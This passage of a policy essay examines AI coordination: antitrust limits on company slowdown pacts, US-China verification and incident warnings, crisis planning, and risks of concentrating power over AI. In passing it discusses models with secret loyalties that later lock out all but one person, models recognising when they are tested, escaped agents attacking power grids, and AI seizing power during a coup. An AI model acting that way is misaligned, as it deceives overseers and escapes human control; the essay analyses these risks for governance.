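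Federal officials suspect AI companies of something similar. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking exemptions from antitrust law. The Trump administration later called the request for an exemption "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to build a lasting barrier against competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

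Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. A general slowdown tends to keep the leader in the lead. However, a warning can be true even if the company giving it profits. Sacrifices that a company makes whether or not its rivals follow are better evidence of its sincerity, and Anthropic did commit to letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

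### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors almost automatically, such as those that fix prices or limit output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", by whether the agreement harms competition more than it helps. An AI company is free to slow down by itself, but an agreement between several companies to slow down looks a lot like a limit on output, because customers get less improvement than competition would have given them.

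Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, which can make shared risks harder to address, since companies may take an expensive precaution only if they all agree to. The law mainly protects customers, but many of the people a slowdown would protect are not customers of any AI company.

The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected this defence, ruling that competitors cannot justify a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

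Four chatbot subscribers have already sued over an alleged agreement of this kind. They filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in California on 18 September 2026 against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They want a court order against the alleged agreement and three times their losses in damages (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

The complaint relies heavily on public statements. On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". According to the complaint, Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support that day. The complaint alleges that a working group of company representatives had been meeting regularly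 since July.

The plaintiffs argue that they will pay the same price for a worse product than competition would have produced. To use invented figures, suppose a $20 monthly subscription would have been worth $30 to a customer by next spring, but is worth only $27 because of a slowdown. The customer loses $3 a month. With 10 million customers, that comes to $30 million a month, or $90 million once a court triples it. Even a mild slowdown might therefore make a company's lawyers nervous.

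The plaintiffs may have trouble proving their case. Agreeing with an essay is different from agreeing to do what it proposes, and Altman's promise to let in outside evaluators does not limit the speed of anyone's research. The plaintiffs also concede in their complaint that any slowdown has not yet affected products on sale. None of the companies had responded in court by early October. Their responses were due in mid-October, and the first case conference is set for 23 December.

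*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object only to private agreements, not to a company slowing down by itself. They also accept that companies may ask the government for regulation, or even for an exemption from antitrust law. If they won, companies that wanted a slowdown would have more reason to seek one from a public authority.

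### A waiver, guidance or neither

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes the essay in which he asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", in which officials would not have to take part. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. Both could be right, because companies probably don't need a waiver to compare notes on how to contain an AI agent, but they would take a large risk by agreeing on when to release their next models.

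Some senators tried to attach an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but the idea has met a lot of resistance. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse. According to Law360, the companies asked Congress and regulators for a "broad exemption" that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which is much more than Amodei asked for in his essay.

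In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts whether companies that coordinate for safety need special protection (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the authorities. One warned that industries have a long history of adopting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought that Congress would write rules that would soon be obsolete, whereas agencies can easily amend or withdraw guidance. A third wanted the government to regulate frontier developers in advance, arguing that their behaviour showed they lacked the right incentives. The Chamber chose the panel and quoted it anonymously, so the answers are more useful for their reasoning than as a measure of expert opinion.

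Several experts suggested that companies seek business review letters. A company describes its plan to the Justice Department, which says whether it currently intends to sue. The FTC can issue similar opinions. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), the two agencies were already updating their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

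A guidance letter from the Justice Department does not stop customers from suing, as they did in the present case. Only Congress can reliably remove that risk. It passed an exemption for Y2K, but the exemption did not cover agreements to fix output. A similar law for AI would therefore protect companies that shared incident reports, but it would not reduce the legal risk of agreeing to slow down.

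That seems about the right place to draw the line. If companies think everyone should slow down, they can ask the government to require it, which gives the public some say in how much progress to give up. Amodei has since moved in this direction. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation that would include "speed limits" on AI systems that improve themselves. Legislation avoids the antitrust problem but not the danger of capture, since the companies would presumably help set the limits.

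### Why the United States and China resist binding limits

An American law would bind American companies but not their Chinese competitors. A March 2026 paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues), concludes that binding international coordination on AI is currently close to impossible.

They argue that the United States and China each have their own reason to refuse a treaty. The United States is home to many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them itself, so it sees no reason to restrict them by treaty. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its models' confidential weights or its training methods. Both countries also believe that whoever first builds a far more capable AI could gain an advantage that no rival could match.

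Other governments are poorly placed to break the deadlock. Chatham House notes that many poorer countries want access to AI more than they want to restrict it, and that the UN's search for consensus tends to weaken whatever it produces. France and Germany lobbied successfully to soften the EU AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models because they feared for their competitiveness. Reis (2025) argues more generally in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* that governments often prefer to rely on powerful companies rather than restrain them, because the companies add to national power. Rivalry between states therefore makes regulatory capture easier by letting companies ask for lighter rules on national security grounds.

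The explanation of China's position is more convincing than that of America's. The American government cannot regulate a laboratory in Beijing as it can OpenAI, and an agreement is one of the few peaceful ways to restrain one. If American officials came to believe that a Chinese model could escape and damage American power grids, they would have a strong reason to want a treaty. The American objection depends on how dangerous officials think AI is, and their view can change within months. The Chinese objection to inspections would remain, and American companies would presumably object to Chinese inspectors too.

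### How much one country can slow down

The rivalry objection is much weaker against some rules than others. When safety rules apply to every developer in a country, cautious developers don't lose customers to domestic competitors that skip tests. Whether the country then falls behind other countries depends on how much the rules delay its developers and how large its lead was.

Judging by GLM-5.2, China is four to seven months behind the United States. If the United States required a 30-day review before each release, every new model would come out a month late. The delays would not add up, because developers could work on the next model during the review.

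A limit on the pace of research is different because the delay accumulates. If American developers progressed at 80 per cent of their normal speed for two years, they would end up 4.8 months behind where they would otherwise have been, which could use up most or all of their lead.

Amodei thinks that an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the danger, and that coordinated pacing need not end the United States' lead. If the lead is only four to seven months, American companies cannot slow down by a year on their own and stay ahead. China would have to slow down too, or export controls on chips would have to hold it back. This is presumably why Amodei wants both talks with China and continued export controls, although the controls may make China less willing to talk. The estimate of the lead is based on a single AI model that anyone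 can download, so the real gap could be larger or smaller.

Some safety rules would even help a country stay ahead. Protecting models from theft is expensive and inconvenient for developers, but requiring it would make it harder for a rival to catch up by stealing one.

### What verification would have to show

A country will accept a limit on its own AI only if it can tell whether its rival is keeping to the same limit. The evidence it needs depends on what the two countries have promised.

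| Promise | What inspectors would have to establish | Would they need the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above a certain size | Where large numbers of chips are and how their owners use them | No |
| Every powerful model passes safety tests | What the model does, and that the tested version is the one in use | They would at least have to run the model |
| No model has dangerous hidden tendencies | How the developer trained the model and what happens inside it | Probably |
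| Research goes no faster than agreed | What the laboratory has achieved, including with models it has not released | Often |

The first promise, to limit the size of training runs, is the easiest to check, and the international inspectorate that Belfield proposes would concentrate on it. But such a limit controls the pace of progress only loosely, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips.

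Access to the weights is a sticking point because they are a developer's most valuable asset and are very easy to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a drive smaller than a phone. Letting inspectors access the weights therefore carries a risk of theft that letting them count missiles does not. A thief could also study a stolen model for ways around its safeguards.

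Inspectors could do part of their job without taking anything away, by questioning a model at the developer's own site through a text-only terminal. At 100 characters a second, the terminal would take more than 300 years to transmit a terabyte. The developer could also give them a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model, to help them check later that the same version is still in use. These methods would help confirm that a model passes safety tests but would reveal much less about hidden tendencies, since a model may recognise when it is being tested.

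Amodei's outside evaluators would see much more, because they would have access similar to an employee's. They would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product, somewhat like the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. This can work where a company and its evaluators trust each other, but it is hard to imagine a Chinese laboratory giving American evaluators the same access, or an American laboratory giving it to Chinese ones.

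The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that coordination should extend beyond one group of countries, and calls for the UN to develop verification that can work between rivals that distrust each other. It suggests learning from arms control. The first American and Soviet limits on nuclear missiles, agreed in 1972, covered launchers that satellites could count. Inspectors gained regular access to missile sites only after a 1987 treaty. An AI agreement might also start with what outsiders can see, such as the largest data centres and the electricity they use, although satellite images cannot show whether a data centre is training a model or answering customers' questions.

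### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

The two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other. On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The proposal left out export controls on chips, which probably made it easier to accept.

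Five days later, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China's State Council confirmed both the next day. The two governments planned another exchange by the end of November. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese announcement still called it AI.

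The announcements on AI set no limits on what either country may build. They fit Chatham House's view that enforceable agreements are out of reach, but not its statement in March that rivalry had halted discussions.

A warning system requires much less trust than a limit on training does. If China sent no warning of an incident, the United States would be little worse off than if there were no warning system. If China secretly broke a limit on training, the United States could lose its lead before it noticed. A government may also have a selfish reason to send a warning. If an American AI agent escaped and attacked a Chinese power grid, China might take it for a deliberate attack, and the United States would badly want to explain that it was an accident. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis for similar reasons, though neither trusted the other.

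A warning channel still has drawbacks. An honest report may reveal how capable a secret model is, and a government that relies on warnings may be less alert when none comes. The channel would work better if the two sides agreed beforehand on what counts as an incident and who should receive the warnings.

### Preparing for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think it may take a serious crisis to break the larger deadlock. They point out that the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to international nuclear safety rules, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 to stricter rules for banks and a new international body, the Financial Stability Board. Governments also strengthened their national cybersecurity authorities after the WannaCry attack of 2017, in which attackers used malicious software to lock computers around the world and demand payment. A crisis makes refusal harder and gives governments a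 reason to act quickly, but they may act badly if they have nothing ready.

The paper therefore recommends preparing the tools now. Chatham House suggests that governments draft treaties in advance, with separate parts that they can combine to suit the crisis, and agree on which uses of AI would trigger a response. The 2016 agreement to phase down HFCs came about this way. The United States had a draft ready years before enough governments were willing to sign. Other recommendations include:

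- emergency powers that take effect under conditions defined beforehand, with oversight by the courts
- formal crisis duties for the AI safety institutes
- teams of experts from allied countries who can respond quickly
- mechanisms for shutting down a model.

Most of this is cheap and would be useful even if no treaty followed. The historical argument is weaker, because the examples are mostly crises that did lead to new rules. The paper includes Covid-19 as a warning, since countries responded separately and quarrelled over where the virus came from. They could easily quarrel over which country's model had caused an AI disaster. And, as Mengesha warns, the first major AI crisis might be too severe for people to learn from.

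A smaller incident might be enough to prompt an agreement. Amodei names the break-in at Hugging Face as one of two reasons for wanting to slow down. The White House accord and the channel with China both followed within about ten weeks of the break-in's disclosure. Domestic politics and trade talks also played a part, so nobody can say how much the incident contributed. But governments with a draft agreement ready could use a near miss to get it adopted, which would be far better than waiting for a catastrophe.

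A draft would also have to deal with verification. Otherwise, negotiators would face the same dispute over weights during an emergency, when each side might suspect the other of causing it.

### Forms of coordination that survive the objections

Neither objection counts equally against every kind of coordination.

| Form of coordination | Objection about markets | Objection about rival states |
|---|---|---|
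| Companies share incident reports and test results | Survives, if they keep prices and release plans out of it | Survives |
| A national regulator sets minimum safety and security standards | Survives, with a threshold for small developers and protection against capture | Survives, if delays are short |
| Companies privately agree to slow down | Fails under current law, or comes very close | Fails if the slowdown outlasts the country's lead |
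| National law limits the pace of development | Avoids the antitrust problem, but companies may shape the limits | Fails if the slowdown outlasts the country's lead |
| The United States and China warn each other of incidents | Survives | Survives |
| The United States and China both limit development | Survives, if governments set the limits | Survives only with verification that both accept |

A country that wants to limit the pace of AI development without falling behind could make the limit conditional. For example, Congress could pass a law that takes effect only once China has adopted a comparable limit and the two governments have agreed on how to check compliance. American developers would lose nothing in the meantime, and China would know what it could get in return for accepting inspections. But the law would not make model weights any easier to inspect, so it might never take effect.

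## Concentration of power

A body that could enforce limits on AI, at home or under a treaty, would need considerable power over developers and their computers. A body strong enough to stop dangerous AI may also be able to misuse it, or may be taken over by someone who will. This objection is more serious than slowness or lost competition, because governments can reform a slow regulator or break up a monopoly, but there may be no way to remove a dictator who controls the most capable AI.

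### Misuse, capture and entrenchment

*Misuse by officials* happens when the people lawfully in charge use their powers for improper ends. A minister might delay a model's release because the developer's owner supports the opposition, or use a system for reporting escaped models to find out what journalists ask their chatbots.

*Capture by a company or leader* happens when someone turns the governing body to their own purposes. It ranges in severity from regulatory capture to a chief executive or president gaining personal control of the AI systems. One route to such control would be secret loyalties, which are hidden tendencies in a model to serve its developers or some small group. A model that helped to run a country's ministries might behave perfectly for years and then lock out everyone but one person.

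*Permanent entrenchment* happens when nobody can remove the people in control. Grey and Segerie list a stable totalitarian regime among the existential risks from AI, alongside extinction, because humanity could not recover from either.

AI could make it easier to seize power by replacing the people whose help a usurper needs. Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that the plotters of the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. The coup still collapsed within three days, partly because commanders refused to storm the Russian parliament. AI systems that flew drones and ran communications would refuse a usurper's orders only if someone had trained them to.

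### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom, a philosopher who also helped to formulate the unilateralist's curse, gives the best-known argument for very strong central power. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one. Bostrom sets the bar for devastation at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. The case for central power then has five premises:

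1. If technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make such devastation extremely likely under present conditions.
2. Under present conditions, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, and nobody can reliably stop states.
3. Restricting research, changing people's motives, keeping secrets and deterring criminals would each help with only some of the dangers.
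4. Extremely effective policing and strong global governance would together stop most of them.
5. Both take years to build, so it may be too late to start once the danger is obvious.

Bostrom supports the claim about future technology with a thought experiment. An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Suppose physicists in the 1930s had instead discovered that anyone could make one from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the secret for long or removed the materials from every home, and many cities would have been destroyed. Nobody knew beforehand that bombs would be hard to make, so Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks nobody should be confident it is false. Even if it is true, it gives no date for such a technology, which could be two centuries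 away. In that case, the hypothesis is a poor guide to what governments should do about AI in 2026.

The claim about present conditions is easier to accept. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion people, that is over 8,000. If one in a hundred of them had the means and each destroyed a city, 80 cities would be lost. States are dangerous because even ordinary motives can push them into disaster. Bostrom's AI example is a race in which the leading developer must either launch a system before it is safe or lose the lead to someone who will take bigger risks.

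The claim that milder measures fall short is weaker for AI. Changing people's motives would achieve little. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy cities would cut the risk from easy weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, because the number of such people a new weapon would need to do its damage could be anywhere from one to thousands. But he accepts that restricting access to materials and equipment works well against some threats. Training a frontier model is one of the easier activities to restrict, because it takes an enormous data centre that only a few companies can afford. Published weights are harder to restrict, like Bostrom's glass and batteries, because huge numbers of people can copy them. So the hypothesis gives a good reason to control how developers train and release dangerous models, but much less reason to watch everyone who owns a computer, unless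 training becomes very cheap.

Bostrom describes a possible system for watching everyone, the "High-tech Panopticon", in which each person wears a device around the neck that sends video and sound to AI systems. If the AI detects something suspicious, an officer reviews the video and can send the police. This would cost about $140 a person each year, less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a forum essay that criticises Bostrom, points out that people often misread him as recommending this. Bostrom says it may be necessary if a particular kind of weapon appears, such as a pathogen that one person could use to kill billions.

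The world would also need strong global governance, because a single country that refused to police its citizens could endanger all the others. Bostrom adds that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, one superpower dominant enough to impose its will in an emergency would suffice. The powers that would protect the world from a black ball therefore need not be legitimate or democratic, which is what worries the critics.

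History supports Bostrom's concern about timing. The United States and the Soviet Union both accepted that nuclear war could happen by accident, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. A new weapon might leave only days to respond. He therefore considers building a surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, while admitting that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", a system of oppression that a later ruler would only have to switch on. He replies that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. That is possible, but every government that came to power in the meantime could use the system, even if no black ball had appeared.

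Bostrom gives no verdict on whether the world should build such institutions. He says almost nothing about the arguments against them and thinks the case for them is about as strong as the hypothesis is probable. He also limits that case to powers that could stop acts nearly everyone opposes or settle disputes that could devastate civilisation. Citing him in support of a general AI authority is therefore a mistake. The first steps he suggests are modest, such as running background checks in some biology laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order.

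The hypothesis can also support the case against centralisation. AI that allowed a few people to rule everyone else forever could count as a black ball, and a body that gathered the most capable AI in one place might give someone the means to obtain it. Bostrom acknowledges that a world government could become a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or special interest captured it, he writes, it could be "game over for political progress".

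### Should there be one Western project?

The fullest argument about centralising AI development itself concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can. Hadshar and Davidson (2024), in *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, ask what would change if the West had one AGI project instead of several. They define centralisation as merging the existing projects or closing all but the leading one. Several developers who all needed a central body's approval to train more capable models would still count as several projects.

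They expect one project to reduce racing between Western developers, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside it could still compete and regulation could also restrain separate companies. Competition is also useful when companies scrutinise each other's models or publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

It is unclear how a centralised American project would affect the race with China. Pooling American computing power might lengthen the American lead, which would give the United States more time to slow down later. But China might pool its own resources in response, and bureaucracy might slow the American project. The government could also find it politically difficult to pause a project it had set up to beat China.

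The effect of centralisation on security is similarly uncertain. Suppose a thief would have a 40 per cent chance of stealing the weights from a single project, or a 25 per cent chance against each of three projects because their effort would be split. With three projects, the chance of at least one theft rises to 58 per cent (1 − 0.75<sup>3</sup>). A single project would also get more help from the government. But it would be a more valuable target, so foreign intelligence services would try harder and might start earlier. Putting the models in one place would not by itself make them secure. In 2024, according to Belfield, no AI company could be expected to stop organised cybercriminals or disloyal employees, let alone a leading state.

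Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that one project would concentrate power. It would have no Western rival with the expertise and the motive to expose secret loyalties or other malpractice. Without competitors, it would be under less pressure to sell its best models, so the rest of the world would have worse AI than the project. It would also probably be closer to the government, because a single president can control one project much more closely than five.

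Their very tentative best guess is that centralising would be harmful on balance because of this concentration of power. Forethought, the research group that published the post, labels it a rough research note. Their firmest claim is that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good. They also think the quality of the arrangement matters more than the number of projects, since a well-supervised single project could be better than several reckless ones.

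They say they would view a single project more favourably if governments could not secure several projects, if regulation failed to restrain them, if China did not respond by speeding up, or if AI were more likely to escape human control than they believe. They put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Their confidence in regulation looks a little optimistic two years later, since the main American safety accord is still voluntary. But a government that has not yet managed to regulate several companies may not supervise one giant project well either.

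Supporters of a single project can reply that every additional developer is another draw from Bostrom's urn. If one badly trained system could do irreparable damage, five careful developers may be more dangerous than one. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided post about the dangers of a single project, accepts that decentralised development may make high safety standards harder to maintain. However, safety research is a best-shot problem, so each developer also adds another chance of finding a method that could protect everyone. But the finder would have to share this valuable method with its competitors, who would need time to adopt it before one of them caused a disaster.

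People also disagree about whether delay is good. Hadshar and Davidson treat bureaucracy as a disadvantage because it might shorten the American lead. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast for safety research to keep up might see the slowness of a bureaucratic project as the best argument for centralisation.

Another argument is that rising training costs will lead to a single project anyway. Hadshar and Davidson reply that high costs reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. Suppose, using invented figures, that training costs each developer $50 billion and total revenue is $120 billion. Two developers splitting the revenue would each earn $60 billion and cover their costs, but three would each earn only $40 billion, so the market could support two. Antitrust law would also hinder a merger unless the government wanted one.

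### Comparing accidents with abuse

Invented numbers can illustrate how the danger of many projects might compare with the danger of one. Suppose that five developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or 9.6 per cent. A single centre has the same 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, but there is also a chance *a* that somebody abuses it. If abuse would be as bad as the catastrophe, the centre's total risk is 1 − 0.98 × (1 − *a*). This is lower than 9.6 per cent only if *a* is below 1 − 0.98<sup>4</sup>, or about 7.8 per cent.

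Changing one assumption at a time moves the break-even point a long way.

| Assumption | Total risk with five developers | Centre's risk before abuse | Centralise only if the chance of abuse is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 9.6% | 2% | 7.8% |
| Half of each developer's risk comes from a cause common to all | 5.9% | 2% | 4.0% |
| All five fail together or not at all | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Racing raises each developer's risk to 3% | 14.1% | 2% | 12.4% |
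| Centralising provokes a foreign race, which raises the centre's risk to 5% | 9.6% | 5% | 4.9% |
| Abuse is twice as bad as an accident | 9.6% | 2% | 3.9% |
| Abuse is half as bad as an accident | 9.6% | 2% | 15.5% |
| Without a centre, there is still a 3% chance of equally bad abuse | 12.3% | 2% | 10.5% |

Developers use similar methods, so their failures would probably be somewhat correlated, and merging the developers would reduce accident risk less than the basic case implies. If all five always failed together, a merger would not reduce accident risk at all, and any chance of abuse would make it worse than not merging.

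Concerns about racing can support or weaken the case for centralisation. If competition makes companies careless, ending it is worth accepting a higher chance of abuse of power. But if centralisation sets off a more intense race with China, some of that benefit disappears.

The harm from an abuse of power would depend mostly on whether the abuse ended. A corrupt director whom the courts removed after a year would do far less harm than a catastrophe that killed millions, but a permanent dictatorship could do more. The important risk is therefore abuse that nobody can correct, and safeguards might reduce that risk even if they did not prevent ordinary scandals.

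Abuse may also make accidents more likely. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, an essay about how a small group could use AI to seize power, argues that the plotters would have to trust the AI with a great deal and could not easily use people to control it. A system with its own aims could then take power for itself. If so, an attempted coup would also risk an AI takeover, and the 2 per cent for the centre is too low.

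The risk of abuse also grows for as long as the centre exists. A 0.8 per cent chance of abuse each year comes to 7.7 per cent over ten years, just below the break-even point in the basic case, and 21 per cent over thirty. So a temporary body might be worth the risk even if a permanent one with the same powers would not be.

Nobody has good estimates of these numbers. Someone who put the chance of abuse at 1 per cent would favour centralising in nearly every row, but at 20 per cent they would oppose it in all of them. Reasonable people could hold either estimate, so the calculation cannot settle the question. It does show that an advocate of a single project needs to argue that abuse is unlikely, as well as that accidents are likely.

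### The power that companies already have

Power can be abused even without central governance, and a few companies already make most of the decisions about frontier AI. In Chesterman's words, "a handful of men" control the computing power, the cloud services and the models. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) accepts that advanced AI could help people build biological weapons and understands why this makes people want to centralise access. But he thinks safety has become a reason for letting a few private companies decide who may work at the frontier and which research they may do. On this view, private gatekeepers are already a form of centralisation that nobody voted for.

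The choice is therefore partly between private and public concentration. A company has no army or police, and its customers can leave for a rival. A government has an army and police, but in a democracy elections, courts and a free press restrain it. Merging the companies into a government project could weaken the restraints on both, because the state would gain the technology and the developers would lose their independence from the state.

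A dispute in early 2026 shows the value of that independence. Amodei asked the US Department of Defense not to use Anthropic's Claude models for lethal decisions or domestic mass surveillance. The two argued publicly, so whoever was right, people learned that these uses were in dispute. If Anthropic had been part of a government project, Amodei would have been asking a superior rather than a customer. But independence offers only limited protection, because a government can turn to another developer if one refuses.

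Rival companies restrain one another only while they stay roughly level. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves so rapidly that the first project to build AGI can decide what happens next in the world. The project might choose to share its power by publishing its models or handing them to political leaders, but nobody could force it to. In that case, having five companies at the start would have made little lasting difference. The danger is greater when AI improves faster and when fewer groups are improving it.

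Hadshar and Davidson suggest ways to stop a leader from pulling so far ahead. Outsiders could oversee how it trains and uses its models. The leader could also be required to offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power (which counts better methods as well as more chips). If effective computing power grew tenfold each year, the buyers would never be more than about a year behind. But every sale would make theft harder to prevent, because the weights would be stored in one more place.

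These measures would need a public authority strong enough to impose them on the leading company. Centralising enforcement can therefore spread power over AI more widely, as long as the enforcer does not take control of the models.

### What safeguards could do

Hadshar and Davidson have not seen a plan for a single project with strong enough safeguards. They ask what would stop it from ignoring its checks and balances once it became hugely powerful. Competitors resist each other because their survival depends on it, whereas a government can abandon a rule it imposed on itself. Chesterman illustrates how quickly this can happen with the export controls on the weights of certain advanced models, which the Biden administration adopted in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce. Safeguards are more likely to last if people outside the project have the means and a reason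 to defend them.

**Separated powers.** The organisation that builds AI should not also decide whether it is safe. The United States learned this with nuclear power, which the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) apply the constitutional tradition of separated powers to AI more broadly, proposing checks and balances among the public, the state, companies and the AI systems themselves. They acknowledge that these checks presuppose a liberal democracy, so their proposal is less helpful for a project in an authoritarian state.

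Power can also be separated by technical means. Bostrom suggests that a surveillance system could be designed to work only when several independent parties give permission, and the same could apply to using a very powerful model. If three office-holders must all agree, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of going along with an abuse, the chance that all three do is 0.8 per cent. The same rule slows legitimate emergency responses. If each office-holder has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, there is a 27 per cent chance that at least one blocks the response. The three are also not really independent if one president appoints them all.

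**Court review.** Courts can protect a company from a minister's spite by asking for reasons and overturning an order that has none. They are less effective when the facts are secret. From 2006 a secret American court authorised the National Security Agency to collect records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. The public learned of the programme only in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about it, and an appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law did not allow it. AI could make review harder. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues note that administrative law expects human officials to give reasons, while agencies increasingly use AI to interpret and carry out policy. An official who followed a model's advice may have little to explain to a judge. Courts also cannot stop someone who already controls enough force to ignore their orders.

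Publishing decisions would have exposed the telephone programme years earlier. An AI authority could publish its rules, decisions and members' votes while withholding details that would help someone make a weapon. The test that now decides which American models count as "covered frontier models" is classified, so it does not meet this standard. Publication works mainly against misuse and early attempts at capture, when people can still act on what they read.

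**End dates.** The law behind the telephone programme had regular expiry dates, and Congress renewed it several times while the public knew nothing of the bulk collection. After the leak, the 2015 expiry date forced another vote, and Congress replaced the programme with a narrower one. End dates are therefore much more useful when the public knows what a programme does. An AI project's models would still exist after its legal authority ended, so the law would have to say in advance who gets the weights and computers, and the recipient would need to be able to take them.

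**Multinational control.** In Belfield's joint project, a president who wanted to turn the AI against domestic opponents would at least have to deal with foreign partners. But partners without physical control may be unable to enforce their rights. In 1943 Britain and the United States agreed not to use atomic bombs against anyone else without each other's consent. In 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, even though British scientists had worked on the American bomb. Allies in an AI project would be safer if they hosted some of the data centres or held part of a key needed to run the model.

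The Manhattan Project also shows how a central project can continue after its original justification is gone. Bostrom recalls that many of its scientists joined because they feared Nazi Germany would get the atomic bomb first, but continued after Germany's defeat. Many of them later called for international control of atomic energy, but they had little influence over the decision. An AI project that means to share its power after an emergency should settle how to do so at the start, while its partners can still leave.

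### Forms of centralisation that mostly escape the objection

The objection is strongest against a body that can use advanced AI itself, weaker against one that can only stop others from using it, and weakest against one that only collects information.

| Central function | What someone who seized it would gain | How others could limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse for incidents and flaws | Companies' secrets and a list of unrepaired flaws | Stop reporting and repair the flaws |
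| Shared fund for safety research | Money and influence over researchers | Pay for research elsewhere |
| National regulator that can delay a release | A way to favour or punish developers | Appeal to the courts, or vote in a new government |
| International inspectors backed by control of chips | Pressure on whole countries | Leave the agreement and make chips, though slowly |
| Single project that keeps its best models for itself | Exclusive use of the most capable AI | Possibly nothing |

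The objection mostly doesn't apply to a clearinghouse that collects only what it needs. Reports of how a model escaped from a test would give an abuser little power over ordinary people. A system that also stored what millions of users asked their models would be a step towards Bostrom's panopticon, even if it had no authority to give orders.

A regulator that can delay releases is more dangerous, because officials could threaten to hold up a company's most valuable product until it did them a favour. Still, a company that lost six months to an unfair order would survive and could complain about it, and the official would not have gained a powerful AI system. Narrow grounds for delay, deadlines and a right of appeal would remove much of the temptation to abuse the power. The regulator would become considerably more dangerous if it could also order developers to hand over their models for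 government use.

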